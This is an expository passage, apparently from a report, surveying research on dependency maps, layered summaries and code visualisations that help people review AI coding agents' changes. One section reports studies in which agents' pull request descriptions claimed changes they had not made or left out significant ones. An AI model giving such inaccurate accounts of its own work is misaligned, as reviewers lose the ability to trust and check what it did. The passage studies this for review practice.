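Models can also skip material without anyone noticing. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (Chinthareddy, 2026) mapped the same Java shopping program with a parser, which breaks code down by the rules of its grammar, and with a language model. The parser took under three seconds. The model took over three minutes and skipped 377 of the 1,210 files, so its map had only 73% as many parts as the parser's. This was partly due to an avoidable problem, since the software cut files short to fit several into one prompt. The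 omissions did limited harm when an AI used the maps to answer 15 questions about the program. It got all 15 right with the parser's map, and 13 right and two partly right with the model's.

Models do much better when they read less at once. In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026), a model looked at one function at a time and found every dependency for 93% of the functions that people checked. Its failures tended to be on functions with hundreds of lines or more than ten dependencies, which are probably the ones for which a reviewer most needs a map.

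Older models were poor at choosing the right level of detail. In *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation*, Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026) had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet draw 4,137 diagrams of 340 projects. Most were seriously incomplete compared with the projects' own diagrams, and the models' diagrams often showed individual pieces of code when the reader needed an overview.

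It makes sense to combine the two approaches, with an analysis tool supplying the links it can establish from the code and the model adding names, groups and suspected links. Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, found that giving a model the extracted dependencies made its diagrams of large programs more accurate. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026) proposes tracing a change's effects by starting from parts whose text resembles the changed part and then following links outwards. Email and Ledger both mention the same table, so a search for similar text could connect them where imports can't.

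A simple program can catch some errors in an inferred map, such as an arrow that leads to a nonexistent box, which is one of the defects that *Query2Diagram* (2026) counts in model-drawn diagrams. *Litmus* (2026) has a second model compare the map with the source code, looking for invented parts, important files that the map lacks, and links that contradict the imports. The second model's instructions are to assume that the first made mistakes, much like Sumner's instructions to the copies of Claude that reviewed Bun. Checking a link that the model included takes fairly little work if the model also gives the relevant line of code, but finding the links it left out may mean reading all the code again.

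### When the map is complete but unreadable

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To check a proof, Lean has to know every earlier result that the proof relies on, so it can produce a dependency map without the gaps found in maps of Java and Python code. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a map of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The map has 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) and 8.4 million links. Looking at each link for one second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 290 days.

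A mathematician would learn nothing from most of those links. Lean inserts 74.2% of them itself, and they don't appear in the text people write. Even for a statement as simple as a + 0 = a, Lean adds references to its machinery for addition and for writing numbers. Li and colleagues give an example that covers a few basic facts about lists. A person would draw the plan as four boxes, but the extracted map has seven boxes and several extra links.

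Even without the automatic links, about 2.2 million would remain. Showing only the most heavily used declarations doesn't help much either, because these are often low-level infrastructure. The second most used is `Eq.refl`, the principle that everything equals itself, with 69,580 links. The Chinese remainder theorem, a well-known result about division, isn't in the top 100.

The remaining option is grouping, which merges many small links into one arrow. Grouping by file reduces Mathlib's 308,129 declarations to 7,563 files, still far too many to draw. Grouping by the name prefix that related declarations share gives larger groups, but 50.9% of links run between them. Merging also exaggerates how much the parts rely on each other. When one Mathlib file imports another, it typically uses only 1.6% of what it imports, so an impact set based on files will include much that the change can't affect.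 A reviewer could use the grouped map to find the relevant area, then the detailed links to see what a change can affect.

The numbers also depend on what the mapmaker counts as a link. An online follow-up, *Technical Report*, mapped a later version of Mathlib and nine related projects with a tool that distinguishes six kinds of link. It found that 78% of links cross between groups, compared with 50.9% in the earlier map. Some of the difference comes from the newer and larger collection, and some from links that the earlier method didn't record.

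### Comparing the map with what people expect

Experienced engineers usually have a rough map in their heads already. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, found a way to use it. The engineer draws the boxes and arrows they expect, and writes rules that assign files to boxes. A tool extracts the real links, moves each one up to the boxes at its two ends, and compares the results. If E is the set of expected arrows and F the set that the tool finds, the comparison, called a *reflexion model*, has three parts:

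- *Convergences* (E ∩ F) are arrows that the engineer expected and the tool found.
- *Divergences* (F \ E) are arrows that the tool found but the engineer didn't expect.
- *Absences* (E \ F) are arrows that the engineer expected but the tool didn't find.

One developer tried this on NetBSD, a version of the Unix operating system with 250,000 lines of code. He knew how Unix systems generally manage memory but had never worked on this one. He needed only seven rules to assign the relevant files to boxes. One rule, for example, put every file with "pager" in its name into a box called Pager. The tool condensed more than 15,000 calls into a handful of arrows, including an unexpected one from the file system to Pager. The developer looked at the calls behind that arrow and learned that the file system used information from Pager to run faster. He worked through several such comparisons in an hour.

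An engineer at Microsoft used the same method on Excel, which had about 1.2 million lines, slightly more than Bun's diff. He refined his map several times a day for four weeks, ended up with almost 1,000 rules, and found the method valuable for planning a reorganisation of the code. The method's inventors reported these successes, and they had no comparison group. Still, the method has an advantage over handing someone a finished map, because the engineer has to commit to a prediction and then finds out where it was wrong, which exercises comprehension as well as recording the structure.

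An arrow reported as absent may still represent a real link. A reviewer of the shop's software who remembers the shared table would draw an arrow from Email to Ledger, and the tool would report it as absent because it can't detect that link. If the reviewer has forgotten the table and doesn't draw the arrow, the comparison will show no disagreement. Murphy and colleagues add that an absence may also mean that the rules left out some of the files.

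Engineers still use this approach. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) builds on it to check systems that run on Kubernetes, which manages the programs behind many online services. Teams that work with coding agents also describe the code's expected structure in *context files*, which an agent loads at the start of each session. These often contain rules such as "code for the browser must not import code for the server". A program can check a rule like this on every diff, so the rule serves as a small specification.

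The rules often describe the program a team would like to have. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules from open-source projects and found that the code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Statements about file and folder locations were much more reliable, with an estimated 2.2% in error. A broken rule may therefore be unrelated to the diff under review, so the reviewer needs to compare the code before and after the change.

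Passing such a check isn't conclusive either, because the checkers also miss dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a test in which ten of them found an average of 77% of the dependencies in sample code. In their own comparison of 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes), they found only 14 new violations. Commits with signs of an AI agent's help broke a rule 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for the rest, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance.

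## How do layered summaries and adjustable detail work, and what do they lose?

A dependency map helps a reviewer decide where to look, but it contains very little about what the code does. To learn that without reading every line, the reviewer needs a shorter version of the code. A tool can make one by hiding some lines or by replacing them with a written description. Hiding is the older method, and its ideas still shape newer tools.

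### Hiding lines

In the 1980s a screen showed about 24 lines of a program, and programmers easily lost track of where they were. George Furnas, in *Generalized Fisheye Views* (1986), proposed showing everything near the reader's place in the text and only major landmarks further away, much as a local newspaper covers a garbage strike in its own town but reports only big events from abroad. He gave each item x a score for how much it should interest a reader who is looking at y:

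interest(x, given y) = importance(x) − distance(x, y)

A program forms a tree, with modules that contain functions and functions that contain lines. Furnas measured the distance between two items in a tree as the number of steps between them, and treated items further from the top as less important.

Suppose a reviewer is looking at one line of a function in the online shop's Ledger module. The line is three steps from the top of the tree and zero steps from itself, so it scores −3. The Ledger module also scores −3, because it is one step from the top and two from the line. The Billing module is one step from the top but four from the line, so it scores −5. A function inside Billing scores −7, and a line in that function scores −9. If the tool displays everything that scores at least −5, the reviewer sees the whole current function, the names of Ledger's other functions, and the names of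 the other modules.

Furnas tested fisheye views on 20 people, using an unfamiliar classification of plants. Participants saw views of two places in the classification and had to work out which came first. They were right 52% of the time with ordinary views, barely better than guessing, and 75% of the time with fisheye views. This shows only that fisheye views help people find their way around, which Furnas attributed to the views displaying the information they needed.

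Twenty years later, Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2006), in *Evaluating a Fisheye View of Source Code*, tested the idea on Java programs with 16 programmers and students. Their tool also raised the score of any line that defined something the reader was looking at. The average task took 50 seconds, compared with 55 in a plain editor, and accuracy was about the same (91% and 89%). The tool helped a lot when it showed the lines people needed. For instance, they took 61 seconds instead of 92 to count how many of the functions or variables used in a passage came from the same file. But the designers had given closing brackets a low score, so the tool often hid them, and people took longer to find the end of a loop than with the plain editor.

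Ben Shneiderman's well-known rule, "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand," leaves more of the choice to the reader. In *The Eyes Have It*, Shneiderman (1996) printed the rule ten times, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it, though he called it only a starting point. The materials he had in mind included program code, and one of his examples was a view of only the lines that differ from the previous version, which is roughly a diff.

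Both approaches show only real lines of the program, and the reader can bring back the hidden ones unchanged. However, the few visible lines often don't explain what a function does. A description can explain forty lines in one sentence, but that sentence may be wrong.

### Code Semantic Zooming

Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su (2025), in *Code Semantic Zooming*, use a language model to write descriptions whose level of detail the reader can change. Their system, CodeZoom, is a set of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It works in five steps:

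1. *Overview.* The agent writes a navigation file for each folder. This lists every file with a short description of its purpose, and shows the order in which the program uses them.
2. *Pseudocode.* For each source file, the agent writes a version in *pseudocode*, which lays out a program's steps partly in plain English. It has a one-sentence goal, a list of the other files it relies on, and the steps. Conditions and loops must follow a fixed format, so that the order of events is unambiguous, but everything else is ordinary English.
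3. *Zooming.* The reader asks for more or less detail about any part. In an example based on the number puzzle 2048, one line of pseudocode covers the mode in which the computer plays by itself. The reader asks the agent to clarify that line, and the agent replaces it with five lines.
4. *Editing.* The reader changes the pseudocode, perhaps by adding a line that suggests the next move to a human player.
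5. *Returning to the code.* The system compares the edited pseudocode with a saved copy and passes the differences to the agent, which changes the source code to match. The agent then writes new pseudocode from the new source code, so the reader can see whether the change came out as intended.

The last step is a useful check, but the same model writes the code and then describes it in pseudocode. If the model misunderstands what a piece of code does, it could make the same mistake both times, and the pseudocode would look right even though the program was wrong.

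Ba and colleagues first described CodeZoom in October 2025. In a later version of the paper, they report a test with 26 master's students, who each worked with CodeZoom and with Claude Code alone. The students had to build a 2048 game and add a feature to an existing open-source program. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding of the code at 5.5 with CodeZoom and 3.35 without it.

The researchers realised after a week that people might misjudge their own understanding, so they gave the remaining 16 participants two multiple-choice questions after each condition. Participants answered 18 of 32 correctly with CodeZoom (56%) and 3 of 32 with Claude Code alone (9%). Each question had eight options, so guessing would have produced about four correct answers out of 32. Although the students had just worked on these programs, their answers after using Claude Code alone showed no sign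 that they had learned the points tested.

This striking difference remained when the researchers compared only the condition each person had tried first. But one of the two questions was about which algorithm the game used to choose its moves, and participants often zoomed in on that part of the pseudocode, so the questions may have favoured the kind of fact that CodeZoom displays. The questions also tested only comprehension. The researchers planted no faults, so the study can't show whether someone who reads pseudocode would notice a mistake in the code.

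Participants also completed the new feature more often with CodeZoom (89%) than with Claude Code alone (59%), which often changed the wrong files. They found the two tools about equally easy to use but reported more mental effort with CodeZoom, and nine of the 26 complained about editing the pseudocode. Some of the extra effort may have produced the understanding.

The sessions lasted an hour and the code was small. Each request currently sends the agent a whole source file and its pseudocode, which Ba and colleagues say would not scale well to thousands of files. A program the size of Bun would need a more selective way to choose what to send.

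### Explanations beside the code

Two designs from 2024 keep the code on screen and attach short explanations to particular lines. The explanations replace less of the reading, but they are easier to check.

*Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is an editor that labels code as soon as an AI assistant suggests it. For a long suggestion, Ivie puts a label in the margin beside each group of lines. The reader can hover over a line to see labels for its parts. In a line that draws charts, for example, the numbers `2, 1` get the label "2 rows, 1 column of subplots". The team added the hover labels late because the margin labels in early versions sometimes weren't detailed enough.

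Thirty-two programmers, mostly graduate students, used Ivie for one short image-editing task and a chatbot for another. They then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the unfamiliar function in each task, and were faster and more accurate after using Ivie. The two tools used the same family of model and mostly gave the same information, but it was harder to find in the chatbot's much longer answers. Placing a short explanation next to the code therefore seems to help in itself. Yan and colleagues also checked 100 of Ivie's explanations and judged 97 correct. All 100 were about two calls to a popular image library, so accuracy may be lower for a company's private code.

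*Natural-language outlines*, developed at Google, summarize a whole function. In *Natural Language Outlines for Code* (Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2024), a model divides the function into sections and writes a short statement for each. One example function plans a route by always going to the nearest unvisited place. Its outline begins with "Compute all pairwise distances between nodes" and "Initialize the tour", then gives the steps of the loop. The reader can view the outline alone or with each statement above its section of code.

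In one version, the model repeats the whole function with the outline statements added, but it sometimes alters the code as it copies. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues also numbered the lines and had the model return only the statements and the line numbers where they belong. This was four to five times faster and couldn't alter the code, though the outlines were slightly worse.

As with CodeZoom, people can edit the outline and have the model update the code. When a developer changed "JSON" to "CSV" in one outline, the model rewrote the code to read CSV files and added a step to convert text into numbers, which JSON hadn't needed.

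The researchers generated outlines for 30 functions from real projects and asked the people who had contributed the functions to rate them. With the best model and method, the contributors rated 24 of the 30 outlines completely correct, five mostly correct and one incorrect. Current models would probably do better, but even a completely correct outline can leave out something important.

Shi and colleagues then tested outlines with people who inspect Android apps for malicious code. The model first scored each function for suspicious behaviour and wrote an outline only if the score was above zero. It gave a score of zero to four of 40 functions that inspectors had previously flagged. When inspectors looked again, they agreed with the model on two of the four, so the other two suspicious functions had no outline. The inspectors, especially the most experienced, liked the outlines, but an inspector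 who relied on them to decide what to read would have skipped both functions.

### What is lost between layers

An outline in the route-planning example is about half as long as its code. A program of half a million lines needs far more compression than that, so a layered summary has to summarise its own summaries. As an illustration, suppose that each layer is one-twentieth the length of the one below, and that each step keeps a given important fact with a probability of 0.95, independently of the other steps. For the original Bun, this gives:

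| Layer | Lines | Reading time at 300 lines an hour | Chance that the fact is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 535,000 | 1,780 hours | 100% |
| Detailed summary | 26,750 | 89 hours | 95% |
| Shorter summary | 1,340 | 4.5 hours | 90% |
| Overview | 67 | 13 minutes | 86% |

The last figure is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. These numbers are invented to show how small losses compound, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a real program of this size. For the fact to have a 0.95 probability of reaching the overview, each step would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.983.

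The assumption of 0.95 can also hold only for a short list of facts. Sixty-seven lines have room for perhaps a hundred facts, while a program like Bun must depend on many thousands. The summary has to leave most of them out, so its quality depends on how well the model judges which ones matter.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that rates a detail as minor at one step will probably do so again at the next. Suppose that 90% of the important facts always survive, and the other 10% each have a 50% chance of surviving each step. The first step still keeps 95% of the facts on average. After three steps, 91% remain, compared with 86% if the steps were independent, but only one in eight of the vulnerable facts survives. A reviewer who spot-checked the overview for well-known facts would find nearly all of them and could easily conclude that the summary was complete.

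The exceptions that a summary leaves out are often what a reviewer needs to know. Suppose the shop's Billing module has a 60-line function with the summary "Refunds the order and emails a receipt." This is true for most orders, but if the order is more than a year old, the function gives store credit instead of money. Exceptions like this can take up much of the code but apply to few customers, so a summarizer is likely to cut them.

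The function also closes the account of anyone who has had five refunds. This is a *side effect*, something a piece of code does beyond its main job, and a summary of the main job tends to leave it out. The assertion that broke page refreshing in Bun also had a side effect. A model could reasonably have described it as a check that a file was on a list, without mentioning that it also added the file to the list.

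Worst of all, the function never checks whether the shop has already refunded the order, so a customer who clicks twice gets paid twice. Because that check isn't in the code, the model has nothing to summarise. It could list missing checks, but it would first have to work out what the function should do, which is much closer to reviewing the code than to summarising it.

Some omissions are deliberate, because Shi and colleagues don't want outlines to record every detail. They also think some comments about tricky code are too important to leave to AI. Their route-planning outline omits the fact that the route always starts at the first place on the list, although a different start can produce a shorter route. Leaving this out is sensible for someone who wants the general idea, but a reviewer trying to find out why a route is poor would need to know it.

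### Checking a summary against the code

If each statement in a summary links to exact lines, a reviewer can read those lines and see whether the statement is true. They can also estimate how reliable the summary is by checking a random sample. If they check 60 statements and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the statements are wrong, provided they would have recognised an error.

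This kind of sampling tests only what the summary contains. To look for omissions, the reviewer has to choose lines of code at random and check whether the summary covers anything important in them. An outline makes this easier because it assigns every line of the function to a statement. A short statement that covers a long stretch of code is a good place to start. The refund function would stand out because it has one short sentence for 60 lines, but the reviewer would still have to think of the case where a customer clicks twice.

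A layer can also help in reviewing a change. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing a function's old outline with its new one to get a short account of the diff in plain English. But if Ledger switches from dollars to cents, the statement "Record the payment" may stay the same, and the comparison would then show no change. The reviewer would also need to see the code diff.

Summaries are also hard to rely on as part of a review record because a model may write something different each time. For example, the explanations can change when a programmer asks Ivie to explain a whole file again. Two reviewers could therefore approve the same code after reading different explanations, and the record would not show what each of them read unless the tool saved it.

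### The descriptions that agents write

Most reviewers already have a top layer, the description at the head of a pull request. When a coding agent submits the request, it usually writes the description too. Three studies from 2026 examined these descriptions using AIDev, a large collection of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Because the studies share a source, they don't confirm each other as strongly as studies of three separate collections would. The agents studied are also older than the current ones.

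In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for pull request descriptions that didn't match the code. Their program scored 23,247 pull requests on whether the description was long enough for the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. It flagged 406, or 1.7%.

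The true share is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that the program had caught only 55% of the clear mismatches and that about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Taken at face value, those rates imply a share of about 2.4%. The program can't determine what the code does, so it would also miss a subtle mismatch, such as a description that misstates the refund rule.

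The researchers also sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the agent described changes it hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, the text was generic or unfinished. When agents reorganised existing code, omissions were the most common problem, at 40.5% of mismatches, and they are harder to catch than invented changes.

Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests flagged for bad descriptions and 80.0% of the rest. Much of the gap comes from one agent, Copilot, which submitted 234 of the 406 flagged requests and had only eight of them accepted. Some of these may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. A difference remained when the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task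 and the size of the change, but the badly described changes may also have had worse code, which reviewers could reject without noticing the description.

Agents don't seem to be worse than people at describing their changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, using several measures of how similar each description was to its diff. The agents scored slightly higher on average. But these measures mostly detect whether two texts are about the same thing, so "Refunds now require approval" and "Refunds no longer require approval" would both look similar to a diff that changes the approval rule. The study also left out pull requests that reviewers rejected.

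Coding agents vary a great deal in how they write, and so do developers' responses to their pull requests. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex used the most headings and lists. Developers merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, the highest share for any agent. They merged 43.0% of Copilot's, which drew the most comments. Cursor received the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate, at 65.2%.

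This is weak evidence that agents should use more headings. Half of Codex's pull requests were closed or merged within 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, and nobody can review much code in that time, however clear the description is. The developers may have read the code before the request was opened, or they may not have read it at all. Codex also tended to make smaller changes, and Watanabe and colleagues caution that easier tasks or better code could explain the pattern.

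### What to show by default

Extra material takes time to read, even when it is meant to save time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials in which Meta measured this extra reading time. When a reviewer at Meta comments that some code needs changing, an AI model suggests a fix to the code's author. In the first trial, from October to November 2024, the reviewer also saw the fix. The control group had no AI fixes.

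Reviewers in the first trial spent 6.7% more time looking at each diff, and diffs spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviews took longer when the tool displayed more suggestions, even if the reviewer neither accepted nor rejected them. Engineers said they felt obliged to check any AI-written code, as well as the diff itself, before approving the diff.

For the second trial, Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers, who could still open them, and left them visible to authors. Reviewers then spent 1.2% more time than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Authors applied fixes for 10.5% of the comments that called for a change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

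Meta's trials tested code suggestions rather than summaries, but a layered summary could also slow reviewers down if they feel they must check every layer. Showing details only on request avoids much of that delay, but it also means fewer people look at them. The trials measured only time and how often authors used the fixes. If reviewers in the first trial were catching bad fixes during the extra minutes, the second design saved time partly by leaving that work to the author.

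## Does a map of the code help people understand it?

In a randomised experiment reported in *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), sixteen developers extended a program with the help of a coding agent. Half had a map of the program beside the chat window, and half had only the chat. Afterwards, both groups understood the features they had built about equally well. Experiments from 2011 found that maps helped a great deal, but those participants were looking things up in finished programs, which is quite different from deciding whether to accept an agent's changes.

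### The interface

Vibe-GUIDE sends the whole project to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions to divide the program into at most eight modules. The model groups code by what it does rather than by folder. Each module appears as a card with a plain name and a short description, and the arrows between cards have labels such as "feeds into".

Eight cards can't hold much detail, so the developer can open more as needed. Clicking a module shows its features, and clicking a feature or an arrow shows an explanation. The developer can also switch to a more detailed map of the modules involved in the latest request, or type a question and get a numbered route through the relevant cards.

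Modules blink while the agent reads or edits them. The ones it changed stay highlighted until the developer's next request, and a list records what the agent added, altered or removed. The model then updates the map from the new code, using the old map as a guide so that unaffected parts stay the same. Developers can also click a module and describe a change, which the system passes to the agent.

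The model draws a new map whenever someone reopens a project, and Chou and colleagues haven't measured how much the modules differ from one map to the next.

### The experiment

The participants were 20 to 30 years old and had a median of 5.5 years' programming experience. All but one used AI coding tools several times a day. Chou and colleagues randomly assigned eight of them to use the full interface and the other eight to use the same interface without the map.

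Participants worked on Python-Markdown, which converts lightly marked-up text into web pages. The first task was to add numbered boxes that other parts of a text can refer to. The second was to turn these into panels whose numbering restarts at each heading, and the third was to combine the panels with the program's table of contents. They had 15 minutes for each task and a set of tests to pass. Anyone who finished early spent the remaining time looking at the code.

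Participants then had about 20 minutes to answer nine questions worth 23 points. The main score was out of 16 and covered the features they had just built. They could still look around the interface but couldn't ask the agent anything new, so the test measured both what they remembered and what they could work out from the map or the chat history.

The language model Claude Opus 5 marked the answers three times without knowing who had used the map. The three runs agreed on 354 of 368 marks, and a fourth run settled the rest. No person marked the answers independently. Agreement between runs of one model is weak evidence that the marks are right, because the runs could share a bias, such as favoring answers that use the map's vocabulary.

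### What the map users understood

The last column of the table gives *Cliff's delta*, which is the probability that a randomly picked map user has a higher value than a randomly picked chat user, minus the probability that the map user has a lower one. It ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means that neither group tends to have higher values. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval.

| Median | Map | Chat only | Cliff's delta |
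|---|---|---|---|
| Features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.03 (−0.49 to +0.53) |
| A feature they hadn't changed (out of 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.39 (−0.23 to +0.78) |
| Relationships between parts (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 | +0.45 (−0.15 to +0.81) |
| Exact locations in the code (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to +0.12) |
| Minutes on task 1 | 10.1 | 9.5 | +0.14 (−0.44 to +0.64) |
| Minutes on task 2 | 10.3 | 14.5 | −0.53 (−0.86 to +0.13) |
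| Minutes on task 3 | 9.6 | 11.9 | −0.50 (−0.83 to +0.08) |
| Extra minutes on later tasks, compared with task 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |
| Confidence in the agent (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 | −0.50 (−0.80 to 0.00) |

The main scores were almost the same, but the interval is so wide that the map could have helped or harmed comprehension substantially.

Both groups did poorly at explaining how their own features worked. Each group earned a total of 44 out of 128 possible points, about a third, even though every participant had passed every test on all three tasks.

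The map may have changed what people learned. Map users tended to do better on how the parts relate, and chat users on where things are in the code. One would expect this from a map of modules and arrows. Chou and colleagues point out that someone who forgets a location can search for it, but may have to read several files to work out how parts fit together. If the difference is real, the map users probably gained knowledge that is more useful to a reviewer. But both intervals include zero, and the researchers treated this comparison as exploratory.

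The clearest difference was that chat users took longer on the later tasks than on the first, while map users hardly slowed down. Chou and colleagues suggest that the map helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. That is plausible, but they hadn't planned this comparison and made around 20 comparisons in all, so one striking result could easily be chance. The times also include the agent's work. Map users sent it only about two requests per task, so one failed attempt could account for several minutes.

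Map users also trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 out of 20 on a combined score, compared with 18 for chat users. Lower trust is useful if it leads people to check more carefully, but the study can't show whether it did.

### What people did with the map

Participants mostly used the map for reading. They made 43 of their 47 requests in the chat, and one person made the other four through the map. Nineteen requests led to an update that named the affected modules. In nine of those cases, the participant looked at an affected module before making another request.

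All eight map users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Four would not let the agent change a personal project this way, and the other four would allow it only when little was at stake or after some checks. Chou and colleagues analysed these answers only for the map users, so the study doesn't show whether people with a map check more or less than people without one. When describing how they would check the agent's work, participants asked for diffs and for tests that the agent couldn't see.

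The tasks gave people little reason to check the code. Participants in both groups pasted the task description straight into the chat, and the tests showed them whether the result worked. They could finish without understanding the program, so the map had little chance to make a difference. Chou and colleagues say they would change this first.

The experiment also had no seeded defects, so even a clear gain in comprehension would not have shown whether map users were better at catching an agent's mistakes.

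### How much eight people per group can show

A study's *power* is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They often express the size of a difference, d, in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

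n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Detecting a medium effect, conventionally half a standard deviation, takes 16 / 0.5² = 64 people per group, or 128 in total.

| True difference, in standard deviations | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with eight per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 26 | 32% |
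| 1.0 | 17 | 46% |
| 1.5 | about 8 | about 80% |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups, so the table includes a small correction. If a map like Vibe-GUIDE's had a medium effect on comprehension, an experiment of this size would miss it about 85% of the time.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With eight people per group, a difference has to be at least 1.07 standard deviations to count as significant. If the map's true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in its favour would be more than twice that size.

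If the scores follow a bell curve, the difference on relationships between parts, a delta of 0.45, corresponds to about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be a large benefit. A new experiment would need about 23 people per group to detect it reliably, which is feasible. Chou and colleagues didn't calculate a sample size in advance. They call the study exploratory and report intervals rather than significance tests, which is sensible with so few participants.

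### CodeCity

Researchers ran larger experiments on software maps long before coding agents existed. In *Software Systems as Cities* (2011), Wettel, Lanza and Robbes tested a map called CodeCity, which draws a Java program as a three-dimensional city. Each building is a class (a unit of code that combines data with the functions that use it), and each district is a group of classes. Taller buildings have more functions, wider ones store more kinds of data, and bluer ones have more lines of code.

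The 41 participants were split almost evenly between industry and universities. They explored a program of either 93,000 or 454,000 lines, the second not much smaller than the original Bun. One group used CodeCity, and the other used Eclipse, a popular programming editor, and a spreadsheet with the same measurements. Participants had up to ten minutes for each task.

CodeCity users scored an average of 5.97 out of 8, 24% higher than the others' 4.80, and took 36 minutes instead of 41, or 12% less time. The difference in scores is about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes roughly 21 people per group, and the groups had 22 and 19.

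The city was most useful when people needed an overview. One task was to estimate how far a change to a class might spread, by judging how many other classes used it and where those classes were. On the larger program, CodeCity users averaged 0.54 points out of 1 and the others averaged 0.04. When people had to find the classes with the most functions, the spreadsheet worked about as well as the city and was slightly faster.

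The size of CodeCity's advantage depended heavily on which tasks the researchers set. The totals above leave out one in which participants had to find the three classes with the longest functions on average. Spreadsheet users scored 0.86 out of 1, while CodeCity users scored 0.06 because they had to customise the tool in a programming language that few of them knew. Wettel and colleagues dropped the task after seeing the results, on the grounds that they hadn't trained people to do this customisation. They had a reasonable case and reported the decision openly, but including the task would shrink CodeCity's advantage from 24% to about 6% in correctness and from 12% to about 3% in time.

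### Maps of a running program

CodeCity works from source code, whereas Extravis displays an *execution trace*, a record of the calls a program makes during a particular run. Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen tested Extravis in *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization* (2011). The tool arranges a program's parts around a circle and draws lines for the calls between them. A second view shows the calls in order.

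The 34 participants, mostly from universities, studied Checkstyle, a 57,000-line program that checks whether Java code follows style rules. Everyone had Eclipse, and half also had Extravis with traces of two runs, the longer of which contained 31,260 calls. The Extravis group took 22% less time (60 minutes instead of 77) and scored 43% higher (17.9 out of 24 instead of 12.5), a score difference of about 1.4 standard deviations.

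Those figures cover six of the eight tasks, because a few people ran out of time before the last two. With all eight, the gain in correctness would be roughly 30%. Extravis helped most when people had to list the calls between two particular parts of the program, where they averaged 3.5 points out of 4 with it and 1.6 without it. Some of these calls involved code that one class inherits from another, so people using only Eclipse had to search several files.

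In one of the two omitted tasks, participants had to explain how a warning gets from the check that detects a problem to the user. This time, people with Extravis took longer and scored slightly lower. Cornelissen and colleagues think this was because the question gave Extravis users no clear place to start in the trace, while Eclipse users picked one check and followed the code from there.

The benefit may also depend on the program. Cornelissen and colleagues cite an experiment by Quante in which 25 students used a different kind of graph built from running programs. The graph clearly helped them with one program, but the differences on another weren't statistically significant.

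The CodeCity and Extravis teams each tested their own tool on tasks they had designed. To limit bias, the Extravis team based its tasks on an existing list of things programmers need to find out, and two of the three people marking the CodeCity answers didn't know who had used which tool. The experiments are still good evidence that a map can help people answer questions about an unfamiliar program.

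### Why those gains may not carry over to approving a change

Participants in the 2011 experiments were given a question, and the display often contained the answer. For example, they could find the class with the most functions by looking for the tallest building. A reviewer has to come up with the question first. In the shop, a map can show that Billing uses Ledger, but the reviewer still has to think to ask whether a customer who clicks twice will get two refunds. The Extravis task about warnings is a little closer to review because people had to find their own starting point, and the tool didn't help with that task.

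Working without a map has also become easier. Eclipse users in 2011 had to search through files to find out what called a class, but a developer can now ask an agent. Chat users in the Vibe-GUIDE experiment could do this while they worked, which may be one reason the map made so little difference to the main scores. Researchers have begun to combine maps with chat. Hansen, Issa and Hasselbring, in *A Chat Assistant for Software Exploration in a 3D Software Visualization* (2026), added a chat assistant to ExplorViz, which also draws programs as cities. Their 11 participants rated the assistant's explanations as largely correct, but the study had no comparison group.

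Neither of the 2011 experiments involved reviewing a change. CodeCity could show how a program had developed over time, but Wettel and colleagues left this feature out because Eclipse had no comparable feature.

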